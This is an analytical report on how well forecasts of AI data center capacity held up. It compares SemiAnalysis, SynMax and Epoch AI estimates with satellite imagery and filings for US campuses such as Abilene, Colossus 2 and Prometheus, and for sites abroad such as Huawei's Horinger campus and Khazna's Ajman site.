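Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast changed by about 1% for capacity built by the largest cloud companies in North America, and by less than 5% for colocation, meaning buildings that developers lease to others. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat this as evidence that delays are rare among real projects.

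A revision measures how much a forecast has changed, not how many projects were late. If 2 GW slips out of a 20 GW forecast and 1.8 GW of new projects comes in, the total falls by only 1% even though a tenth of the original capacity is late. A forecast can also be wrong without being revised. SemiAnalysis supports its record with correct calls on individual companies, such as delays at sites that Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave. These calls are some evidence of accuracy, but a firm that follows thousands of buildings will get some right. Unlike SynMax, SemiAnalysis hasn't published a test of a whole vintage of forecasts.

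SemiAnalysis has a sensible way of deciding which projects to count. It looks for at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power, and approved permits. It also accepts that well-funded projects can fall far behind schedule, and has moved its forecast for Oracle's New Mexico campus to 2029, while Oracle has told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

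Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, put the resulting US total for 2026 at 21 GW. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026) answered that about 2 GW of this had no cleared land in July, and that several more gigawatts would have to open before their median predicted dates to reach that total.

The back-test gives a rough check on SynMax's answer. Getting from 21 GW to about 15 means removing the 2 GW and another 4 GW or so. In the test, about 31% of capacity due before its median date was on time, as was about 91% of the rest. Applying those rates gives 0.31 × 4 + 0.91 × 15 = 14.9 GW, which is consistent with SynMax's own record. SynMax also argues that 21 GW would be possible only if it were missing projects, and that it sees no evidence of this. But its September list had missed 5.3 GW. Fewer unlisted projects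 can appear in five months than in ten, but some still could.

### Denials that may be true

OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all told the Financial Times that their projects were on schedule, but images from early April 2026 seemed to contradict them. At a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, builders had cleared six plots and begun work on one building. Epoch AI recorded that the developer, Vantage, had promised only the first building for late 2026, and expected the whole campus at the end of 2028. Tom's Hardware describes a 1.4 GW campus due in the second half of 2026, which would put it far behind schedule. SynMax thought that one building by the end of the year was possible but that 2027 was more realistic. The dispute over this site may therefore concern a delay of only a few months to one building.

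The promised date is also for handing the building to the tenant, who then still has to install and start the computers. At Vineland, Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded from the chillers that the builder had delivered 25 MW around October 2025 and completed the 50 MW hall in January or February 2026. SynMax, using a drone, found the same hall cold in June. Both accounts can be right if the hall had been delivered but was not yet in use.

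Delays can also go uncounted when developers change the announced opening date. Sightline Climate counted 26% of expected 2025 capacity as delayed and another 10% of projects as having pushed back their dates. An analyst who compares openings only with the latest announced date will find fewer delays than one who compares them with the original date. SynMax now records both the original and the latest dates.

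News reports then made delays sound like cancellations. TechSpot (2026) presented Sightline's worldwide estimate as a US estimate and wrote that the projects would be "delayed or canceled". Sightline had found nine cancellations among 777 projects, or about 1%. The true number is probably higher, because developers seldom announce cancellations. In July, five months after Sightline's count, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, repeated the February figures, including the 5 GW under construction, and attributed them to a firm called Currence.

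### No register of openings

As of early December, there is no full-year count for 2026 to compare with the forecasts of 14 to 16 GW and 21 GW, but the dates for some narrower forecasts have passed. Early in the year, SynMax's *ERCOT 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* predicted that 3.1 of the 4.7 GW due in Texas by August would not be ready. About half of the 4.7 GW was for cryptocurrency mining. SynMax's *PJM 2026 Vulcan Summer Analysis* predicted the same for 2.2 of 5.6 GW in the region of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Anyone with access to the later data could check both forecasts, but would have to rely on commercial lists to decide what had opened.

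Those lists are also why a count for 2026 may not settle the dispute. Data center owners, unlike power plant owners, don't have to report when their facilities open, and few volunteer the information. QTS, a large developer, shows the status of its projects on its website, but Latitude Media (2026) reports that Amazon, Meta, Vantage and the Stargate project do not share their timelines. If firms' estimates of how much capacity opened in 2025 differ by more than a factor of two, each firm may conclude that the 2026 results confirm its own forecast.

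PJM will supply a partial substitute. Boyd (2026) says in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that every May PJM will compare its past forecasts of data center demand with the actual load that utilities report. That load is metered electricity, so an empty hall cannot be mistaken for an open one. But the comparison covers one region and will not show the month in which any particular building opened. It measures total demand, which can fall short of a forecast because buildings opened late or because their chips were less busy than expected.

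## Five US campuses forecast to reach a gigawatt in 2026

When Epoch AI launched its database on November 4, 2025, it named five US campuses that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. All five months have now gone by. The sample is much smaller than the 168 projects in SynMax's test, but anyone can follow each campus building by building and see where the forecasts went wrong.

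Nobody publishes meter readings for these campuses, so the dates on which they passed a gigawatt are uncertain and come mostly from Epoch AI's own later estimates. Those estimates draw on newer images, company statements and drone video, but an error in Epoch AI's general method could affect both the forecasts and the estimates used to check them.

### Forecast and outcome

Epoch AI made the forecast in facility power, but its site pages now give IT power and its June 2026 data file gives only H100e. The table below converts both to facility power. It first converts the June figures to IT power, using the H100e per megawatt on the current site pages. It then multiplies all IT power by Epoch AI's default peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for Oracle and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Either default might apply to Microsoft and Meta, so the table uses both for them. A dash means that Epoch AI's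 changelog records no revision that month.

| Campus | November 2025 forecast | April 2026 revision | June 2026 file | Latest estimate | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | January 2026 | – | March 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | February 2026 | – | July 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | – | Stays below 1 GW | Stays below 1 GW | Too small, not late |
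| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | Final size cut | August–October 2026 | January–July 2027 | 8–14 months |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026, unconfirmed | 4 months or more |

Every forecast was too optimistic. Epoch AI expected all five campuses to pass a gigawatt by the end of July, but only two had. Counting from the forecast date, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 took about twice as long as expected, and Abilene took at least 1.4 times as long. Three cases are too few to estimate a correction factor, but the errors are all in the same direction, which looks more like bias than bad luck.

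The forecast was much closer on total capacity. Five campuses at a gigawatt each make 5 GW, and on Epoch AI's current dates the five had 4.2 to 4.4 GW of facility power at the end of July. By then Colossus 2 was well over a gigawatt and Fayetteville was not far under. Counting the sites that have crossed a threshold exaggerates small errors, so adding up the megawatts is a better way to measure total capacity.

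### What the dates rest on

An "operational" entry in Epoch AI's database may be based on a company's confirmation, signs in an image, or a predicted date that has passed without anyone changing it. These are easily confused. In its June data file, Epoch AI listed Prometheus at 760,000 H100e on May 28, 2026, under the label "observed frontier", but nobody had observed that figure. The label seems to have meant only that the date was in the past. The current page gives 419,000 for the same day, 45% less.

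New Carlisle has no chillers to count, so Epoch AI estimates the campus's capacity from roofs, backup generators and air quality permits. The best confirmation of its estimates concerns the first seven buildings. In October 2025 the head of AWS said about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running there, which fits the 398 MW of IT power Epoch AI had estimated. Around the same time, DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) called the campus fully operational, although Amazon planned 30 buildings.

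Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the campus passed a gigawatt on March 23, 2026, when buildings 12 to 16 opened. Those buildings still had a few unfinished generators on February 9, and the opening date is inferred from how long earlier buildings took to open from a similar state. The opening brought the campus to 910 MW of IT power, or about 1,090 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that a second firm working from satellite images also estimates that the campus reached a gigawatt in March. But if the true peak PUE were below 1.10, New Carlisle would have stayed under a gigawatt until buildings 17 and 18 opened.

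Epoch AI dates those two buildings to October 19 by adding its usual lag to the roof date, then four more months for unfinished cooling units and commissioning. In the June file they were due on June 21. Their opening took the campus to 1,037 MW of IT power. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Epoch AI's milestone as a gigawatt of IT power. By that measure, New Carlisle would be nine months late instead of two.

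Colossus 2 has better documents behind it. SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, describes three blocks of chips with about 210, 220 and 400 MW of server power. Multiplying by the usual IT overhead of 1.14 gives the site's history:

- October 2025: 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW of IT power
- April 2026: 430 × 1.14 = 490 MW
- June 2026: 830 × 1.14 = 946 MW

The first two steps match the cooling equipment in the images. The filing described the third as a future expansion, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats it as complete because the cooling and turbines in place by June could support it. Epoch AI estimates that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, both slightly below 946 MW. Even 850 MW would mean more than a gigawatt of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, so the gigawatt crossing is fairly safe. However, the chips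 may have started running later than the cooling, which no image would show.

xAI had projected 12 months from the first land clearing to a gigawatt, and it took about 15 and a half. Another forecast was further off. Six months after xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that it had secured enough power to deploy over a gigawatt that quarter, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Secured power is an upper limit on what a builder can switch on, and xAI needed about half a year longer, or more, to get there.

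Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2's eventual computing capacity held up well. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026. As recently as November 6, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second. Later that month, Epoch AI raised its estimates for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100e, which makes it the largest known AI data center on both measures.

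The Fayetteville forecast was wrong in a different way, because the campus was smaller than forecast. Fayetteville is Microsoft's Georgia site, also called Fairwater Atlanta, and a sister to the Wisconsin campus. Its first two buildings started operating in October 2025, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reports the same date. Microsoft would not tell the newspaper the site's exact location, so reporters found it through a public records request.

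Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now puts the finished campus at 636 MW of IT power, or 760 to 890 MW of facility power. The campus would need a peak PUE of 1.57 to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI had called the site borderline from the start, and its forecast of the campus's size was slightly too high. Two more buildings are under construction, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft is the tenant.

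The date for Fayetteville's last two buildings is also uncertain. In mid-May 2026 equipment was still sitting around building 4, and Epoch AI judged that the building was in commissioning, the testing that comes before a hall opens. Epoch AI lists both buildings as operational in its June 14 entry, but the newest satellite image on the page is from May 13, and the June file had already given June 14 as an expected date. The date may well be right, but no published evidence confirms it.

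### Tents waiting for electricity

Meta built part of Prometheus out of weatherproof tents to save time, and leased or built ordinary halls for the rest. In January 2026, five more halls began running alongside the first, bringing the campus to 368 MW of IT power. By May 18, one group of tents looked structurally complete, and most of a second and third group further north had roofs. A rule that estimates opening dates from when the roof goes on would predict that these tents open within a few months.

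Each group of six tents depends on its own gas power plant. Infrared video from August 31 showed four tents running, which raised the total to 471 MW. That video is the strongest evidence for any of the recent dates at the five campuses. Video from August 19 showed no turbines running at the northern plant, and on September 8 a full set stood there idle.

Epoch AI projected that the first two plants would be fully running by November 30, for a total of 676 MW, based on documents that variously gave the third quarter, November and late 2026. Its late-November totals include 676 MW for Prometheus, but that is the projected figure, so it isn't evidence that the plants started on time.

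Even if they did, the campus has only 810 to 950 MW of facility power. To pass a gigawatt, it needs more halls from the developer Vantage, which is due to finish three in January, April and July 2027. The first is enough if peak PUE is 1.4, but all three are needed if it is 1.2. The third group of tents depends on a plant due in 2028.

Part of the apparent delay comes from how the campus is defined, since the buildings that Epoch AI removed from its estimate in April were never late. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* also counts leased and cloud capacity elsewhere in the region that is linked to the same cluster, and on that basis says Meta has already reached a gigawatt. This broader count may be more useful for estimating how large a model Meta can train, but it can't be compared with a forecast for one campus.

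### Abilene, building by building

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the program through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building AI data centers. Crusoe is putting up eight nearly identical buildings there, with 103 MW of IT power each, so an estimate of the campus's capacity comes down to how many are running. These are the current dates from Epoch AI:

| Buildings | State in images | Estimated start | Basis for the date |
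|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished on September 26, 2025 | September 26, 2025 | Image, and Crusoe's announcement four days later |
| 2 | Unfinished on September 26, finished by January 15, 2026 | December 24, 2025 | Completion date in a state building filing |
| 3–4 | Looked finished on March 24, 2026 | May 23, 2026 | One month after a post by Oracle |
| 5–6 | Roofed in late July 2026 | September 10, 2026 | Oracle's earnings call |
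| 7–8 | Roofed in late July 2026 | November 1, 2026 | Pace of building 3 |

Builders began clearing land at the end of May 2024 according to Epoch AI, or in June according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. The first shell was complete by December. At the end of June 2025, chillers stood beside building 1 and Oracle had started delivering racks of chips, but the interior work was not due to finish until September. Images also closely track the on-site gas plant, from land clearing in December 2024 to completion 13 months later.

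The sources first disagree about Abilene's capacity in September 2025. On September 30, Crusoe announced that the first phase, buildings 1 and 2, was live. Cleanview accepts this, and calls the 12 months from the start of vertical construction the fastest it has measured. Epoch AI looked at an image from four days earlier, in which cars were parked neatly at building 1 but trucks and construction equipment still surrounded building 2. Epoch AI therefore counted only building 1 and added building 2 in December. Abilene's capacity that autumn was 206 MW by Cleanview's count and 103 MW by Epoch AI's.

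By January 15, 2026, building 3 at Abilene appeared to have all its power and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expected it to run within three months. In the March 24 image, buildings 3 and 4 looked complete. On April 17, Epoch AI estimated in a review of the Stargate sites that Abilene had four buildings operating and 0.6 GW of facility power.

Five days later, a post by Oracle led Epoch AI to halve this figure. Oracle reported 200 MW, only two buildings' worth, so Epoch AI moved buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May. It also reexamined buildings 7 and 8 and moved them from July to November, which pushed the gigawatt date back by four months.

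The April error was a factor of two, larger than Epoch AI's usual margin of 1.4, and was not caused by fan measurements. Building 3 still wasn't running 97 days after an image showed all its visible equipment in place. The remaining work was indoors, and the only outside sign of it was a half-empty parking lot, which gives no reliable way to predict when the building would start running.

The corrected date is no more certain than the original. Epoch AI set it one month after Oracle's post, noting that buildings 3 and 4 would then have taken 16 months from land clearing to operation, the same as building 1. Crusoe's permits scheduled the two buildings to finish in March, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, wrote in June that they still weren't online. The first solid evidence that they were running is Oracle's September statement that six buildings had been delivered, which depends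 on Epoch AI's assumption that "delivered" means the chips were installed and ready.

At Epoch AI's preferred estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building, six buildings at Abilene have 882 MW, and the campus passes a gigawatt only with the seventh, at 1,029 MW. The grade for Abilene therefore depends entirely on the entry for November 1, which is a projection. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, and the latest satellite image on Epoch AI's page is from July 27.

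The reasoning behind the November 1 estimate for building 8 is also out of date. Epoch AI judged that building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as building 3 had in September 2025, and that building 3 had started seven months later, in April. But its own table now has building 3 starting on May 23, eight months after September. The same reasoning would put building 8's start in late November, or in December or later if Cleanview is right about June. Abilene seems more likely than not to have passed a gigawatt by now, and an analyst could check for a new image or a statement from Oracle.

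Images also didn't show how well the running buildings worked. According to Cleanview, which cites The Information, problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during the first winter. Capacity estimates don't account for such outages. Images couldn't have predicted a change of customer either. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene to about 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the neighboring 900 MW site, which Epoch AI now lists as a separate data center.

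### Causes that images show and causes that they miss

Three smaller or less advanced projects have better-documented delays, mainly thanks to Knuhtsen and colleagues, who compared builders' promises with images and filings.

| Project | Visible from above | Known only from documents or statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, Vineland, New Jersey | Half of the chillers missing for months after the shell went up | Late suppliers, and trouble with an air permit |
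| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | Several buildings without chillers | Redesign for new chips, permits, bad weather |
| Oracle, Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Steady construction | No approved route for the gas pipeline |

Before Vineland, DataOne had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 it promised Nebius 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. It used precast concrete and prefabricated parts and put up the shell very quickly, but installing the equipment inside and on top of it was slower. In June DataOne postponed the first delivery to August, and an executive later blamed late suppliers for stretching the schedule from four months to six.

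In September the executive said that the full 50 MW building was about to be delivered. An image from that month showed only enough chillers for 25 MW going onto the roof. On December 15 workers were still installing the second batch, so the campus had about a quarter of the 100 MW promised for the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building was finished four or five months late, after 10 or 11 months of work, which they still call very quick for the industry.

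Counting chillers worked well here. Anyone with the September image could have known that the executive was wrong and estimated by how much. But the image could not show the permit trouble at the site's own power plant. Nebius and its partner secured 400 MW of ship engines from a Norwegian manufacturer, but Cleanview reports that opponents have repeatedly blocked the air permit. If the plant doesn't qualify as a "minor" source of pollution, the developer will need a "major" permit, which would take years.

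Denton had the same visible symptom, but the causes were different. Core Scientific builds and runs data centers for CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. In late 2024, Core Scientific planned to start delivering capacity by the middle of 2025. A quarter later, it promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. It also disclosed problems with permits and said that a redesign of Nvidia's GB200 system had forced changes to the buildings. In its report for the second quarter of 2025, it blamed weather and construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed.

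An image from October 29, 2025 showed several buildings at Denton still without chillers, and with two months left the target was clearly out of reach. The figures in Epoch AI's June 2026 file are consistent with this: 40,000 H100e at the end of 2025, 130,000 in late February, and an expected 250,000 by the end of June. To judge how late the site would be, an analyst would also want to know the cause, since a redesign, unlike a wet summer, may affect every building still to come.

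### A pipeline missing from the picture

Images gave no warning in New Mexico, where Oracle is building Project Jupiter, another Stargate site. Its four large buildings will run on gas, with no planned connection to the grid. Construction began in September 2025. Cleanview found no vertical construction by April 2026, but on June 22 Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* showed structural work under way on the main buildings, along with a solar array and water basins. Epoch AI judged this consistent with completion in 2028.

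The images alone were enough to make a reasonable forecast. The first structures appeared between April and June 22. Adding SynMax's median lag puts the first building's opening between about June and August 2027, close to the first half of 2027 that Oracle gave investors on its June 10 earnings call.

According to the filings, however, the original plan relied on two sets of gas turbines. The applicant asked the state to treat each set as a minor source of pollution, which means it would emit less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In December 2025 the state's environment department replied that one set could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In March, after receiving about 7,155 comments, the department postponed its decisions from April to July and ordered a public hearing. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on April 27 and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity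 from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons.

That solved the pollution problem, but fuel cells need gas as well, and the campus has to get 400,000 dekatherms a day through a pipeline that nobody has built. The contract had the pipeline in service by August 15, 2026. Then:

- On March 20 the state land office refused to let it cross state land.
- On April 13 staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves such pipelines, objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The builder had 30 days to fix this and failed.
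- On May 15 FERC opened a full review, which ended the builder's hope of a fast approval.
- In July the land commissioner refused again, citing little revenue for the state and harm to the environment, as D'Ammassa (2026), in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, reported.

Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for first power to 2029. By August the pipeline had been delayed to February 2027 (Stan 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In October New Mexico's attorney general called FERC's review inadequate (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*).

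Oracle still said publicly in September that the project was on schedule, but it also sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party when events are outside its control. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that this would let Oracle delay payments if the campus misses its 2028 target. Both positions can be true, because a careful tenant would protect itself against a delay that it still hopes to avoid. But the notice is better evidence than the press statement, because sending it hurt Oracle, whose shares fell more than 3% that day.

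By October, Oracle was considering bringing in gas by truck (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). A tanker of liquefied gas holds very roughly 800 to 1,000 dekatherms, so the full campus would need 400 to 500 loads a day. Trucks might allow one building to start early, but they could hardly replace the pipeline.

The published forecasts for the site also refer to different events. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the whole campus will reach 1,750 MW of IT power and 5.1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2028, while SemiAnalysis forecasts first power in 2029. Epoch AI therefore expects the whole campus to be running before SemiAnalysis expects any of it to have electricity, so the forecasts differ by more than their dates suggest. SemiAnalysis's forecast will probably prove too pessimistic if the pipeline opens in February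 2027, but even 2029 could be too early if the legal challenges succeed.

A pipeline leaves a cleared strip many miles long that satellites can photograph, so an analyst who knew the route could check each month whether digging had started. But the route is in the FERC application, and an analyst who has read far enough to find it will already know about the refusals.

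## Horinger and Ajman: sites without public permits

US agencies published the filings that explained the trouble in New Mexico. Elsewhere analysts often have far fewer documents, and Epoch AI warns that a site may have no permits online. Analysts then rely on images, company announcements and whatever local officials choose to publish. They have used this approach to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and to check the builder's dates for Khazna's campus in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates.

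### Huawei's campus from above

Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that its Horinger campus had about 81,000 H100e in operation, or 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists the site's IT power as 170 MW.

The campus has three zones, each with nearly identical three-story buildings. An image from August 18, 2026 showed roofs crowded with cooling towers and chillers in the South zone. In the North zone, one building had three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling at all. That is too little cooling for racks of modern AI chips, and the equipment had not changed for at least six months, so the North buildings were probably not waiting for a delivery. Cottier and Bye therefore left the North zone out. For the four remaining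 finished buildings, two in the South and two in the West, the cooling model's estimate was 286 MW of IT power in total.

They also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had colored "ghosts", because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and a turning blade appears in a different place in each. Three of the four buildings had shown signs of operation by August.

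These clues give only a rough start date. Epoch AI lists one South building as unfinished on May 12 and running on August 18, so it could have started at any time in those 14 weeks.

### The part that comes from chip sales

To get from 286 MW to 170 MW, Epoch AI makes an assumption that the calculations for Omaha and Abilene didn't need. It multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, which gives about 217 MW for the four buildings and 170 MW for the three that are running. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports that the New Area has 62 computing centers, so 76% is an average over many sites that may have little in common with Huawei's.

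Cottier and Bye then inferred the chips from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start work four months after their sale. This put a mix of two Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, in the first building and only 910Cs in the others. They rate a 910C at about 0.76 H100e. A 910B is worth about 0.34, going by the totals in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The sum is roughly:

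- 105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800 H100e
- 8,000 × 0.34 = 2,700 H100e

The total of 82,500 is close to the published 81,000. Cottier and Bye checked the chip count against Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March, so Horinger would have taken about 11% of them. That share is plausible, but so is 6% or 20%, so the check would not have ruled out an estimate half or nearly twice as large.

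Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The table shows how the central estimate changes if one assumption is wrong and the rest hold.

| Change in assumption | Capacity in operation |
|---|---|
| None | 81,000 H100e |
| The fourth building is already running | 104,000 H100e |
| Every rack is full | 107,000 H100e |
| The chips are Nvidia B200s | about 205,000 H100e |

The last row lies far outside the interval, so the interval depends on the assumption that the chips are Huawei's. That assumption is reasonable at Huawei's own campus. It is also supported by the company's documents, though not by other evidence here, which mention the "hypernode" servers it designed mainly for large AI models. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* shows that a campus with almost the same IT power can have well under half the computing capacity if its chips are slower.

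Colossus 2 had 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger, a difference that can be measured from images. By Epoch AI's estimates, it also had 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt, which images don't show. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 14-fold difference in computing capacity that Cottier and Bye report. Later in November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which put Horinger at 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity.

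Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Cottier and Bye thought that two others probably matched or slightly exceeded it. For one of them, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 H100e, about 50% more than Horinger, and projects 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. It lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as a possible owner of the chips.

### A projection without building plans

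Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in February 2028, and the first step toward that total is the fourth building. Around September 23, 2026, the local government announced that the building had completed its "acceptance filing", so Chinese officials do publish some records. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers, which put its estimate for the building at December 22.

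The rest of the growth comes from a single building that was under construction in August. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. Epoch AI averaged the two to get about 640 days. SynMax's median lag for US sites would put the opening in the summer of 2027 instead.

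Epoch AI based the new building's size on a report that it can support 100,000 AI chips. It assumed that the building would use a coming Huawei chip, the Ascend 950DT, and again that 76% of the places would be filled. Those 76,000 chips add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, so the new building would have little more than half the capacity per megawatt of the older ones. Part of this gap may come from the unit, which counts only peak 8-bit speed. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia's H20 scores poorly in H100e but may beat the H100 at running trained models, because it has a lot of memory bandwidth. Huawei may also be unable to supply the chips. Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to limit Huawei's output until about 2028.

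According to one report, the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed that plan. US permits often list the buildings a developer plans to add, whereas the Horinger projection covers only buildings already under construction. This matters little for early 2028, because at the usual pace a building begun after the August image would open around May 2028 or later. So Cottier and Bye's conclusion that Horinger will stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028 is fairly safe. But the projection is almost no help in estimating the campus's final size.

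### Khazna's announcements in Ajman

Khazna Data Centers, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced the Ajman project in October 2024. The company planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. FAS compared Khazna's statements with free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

| Khazna's statement | What images showed |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2024: ground broken | October 14: site outlined, soil disturbed inside it |
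| October 2024: operational by the third quarter of 2025 | August 22, 2025: steel still going up |
| April 21, 2025: steel structures complete | April 3: foundations unfinished. August 22: steel nearing completion |
| April 2025: first phase complete in December 2026 | November 13, 2025: roof well advanced |

The groundbreaking did take place. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed fenced construction yards on the land, but nothing in it indicated a data center.

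The claim about steel was about four months premature. The August image makes it very hard to defend. The April 3 image alone doesn't prove the claim was premature, because it was taken 18 days before the press release. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but suspects the company timed the release to look further ahead than it was.

The same April release moved the opening from the end of the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, a delay of 15 months. Some of that delay may be a change of definition, since the earlier date was for the site to be "operational" and the new one is for completing an "initial project phase". Khazna had also promised in October 2024 to finish within 15 months, by January 2026, and the new date is 11 months later than that. December 2026 is 26 months after the October 2024 announcement, and FAS gives 18 to 30 months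 as the usual time for a data center from concept to commissioning.

An analyst with the April 3 image could have doubted the original date before Khazna changed it. Even if the first structures had gone up that day, SynMax's median lag would have put the opening in late May 2026. At the pace of the fastest builds SynMax has recorded, the site could still have opened in the third quarter of 2025, so the original date was unlikely but not impossible. It is too early to judge the revised date because December 2026 has only just begun.

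Free images were enough for FAS's retrospective analysis. FAS notes that recent sharp images are harder to get than old ones, so following Ajman month by month would have cost more.

### How much of the world the database covers

Analysts already knew about both campuses. To estimate how much it has missed, Epoch AI compares its sites with the number of AI chips in the world. Only a few companies design most of those chips, and financial reports contain evidence of their sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) lists them as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

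The method is simple in outline. If a company earned $30 billion from chips that sell for $30,000, it sold a million of them, and if each is worth 2.5 H100e, that makes 2.5 million H100e. Epoch AI adds up such estimates for all the chip designers, using company disclosures and analysts' reports on prices and volumes. Then

coverage = H100e at the sites in the database / H100e of all chips sold

If the sites held 9.2 million H100e and the world 20 million, coverage would be 46%, which is Epoch AI's latest estimate.

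Epoch AI's 90% interval for its sites' share of world capacity is 30% to 79%. If the capacity of those sites were known exactly, the interval would imply a world total between 0.58 and 1.53 times the central estimate. The sites' capacity is also uncertain, because the chips at most of them are inferred, as at Horinger. The estimates of site capacity and world capacity also share some evidence. For example, Epoch AI estimates how many chips xAI owns from xAI's data centers, so comparing the two estimates could not reveal an xAI site missing from the database.

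Coverage rose quickly at first. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* puts it at 15% in November 2025, when the database had 13 sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 44% in September 2026, with 86 sites. The first 13 sites added more than a percentage point each, the next 73 about 0.4 points each, and the ten or so since then about 0.2 each. Because the world total was also growing, these figures understate the later additions. Still, the easy gains seem to be over, and much of the remaining capacity is probably spread over many smaller sites.

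### What lies outside

Sites under 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing capacity. A hundred sites with 40 MW of IT power each, filled with B200s, would hold about 4.8 million H100e, more than four times what Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in early November. FAS adds that small data centers often occupy existing buildings in cities or business parks and lack the features that make a large campus recognizable. Many converted buildings also lack these features, and the construction that analysts usually watch for took place years ago.

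In leased halls, it is hard to tell which tenants run AI, as at the shared buildings in Melbourne and Atlanta. Epoch AI also chooses to leave out most data centers that opened before 2024. These sites would be easy to find, but omitting them lowers coverage because their chips still count toward the world total.

The missing capacity isn't spread evenly, so nobody should take the 46% and apply it to one country. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. It counted chips by how they were obtained:

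| Source of the chips | Estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Rented remotely, outside China | 1,026,000 |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. After news broke of prosecutors' allegations against executives of the server maker Supermicro, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

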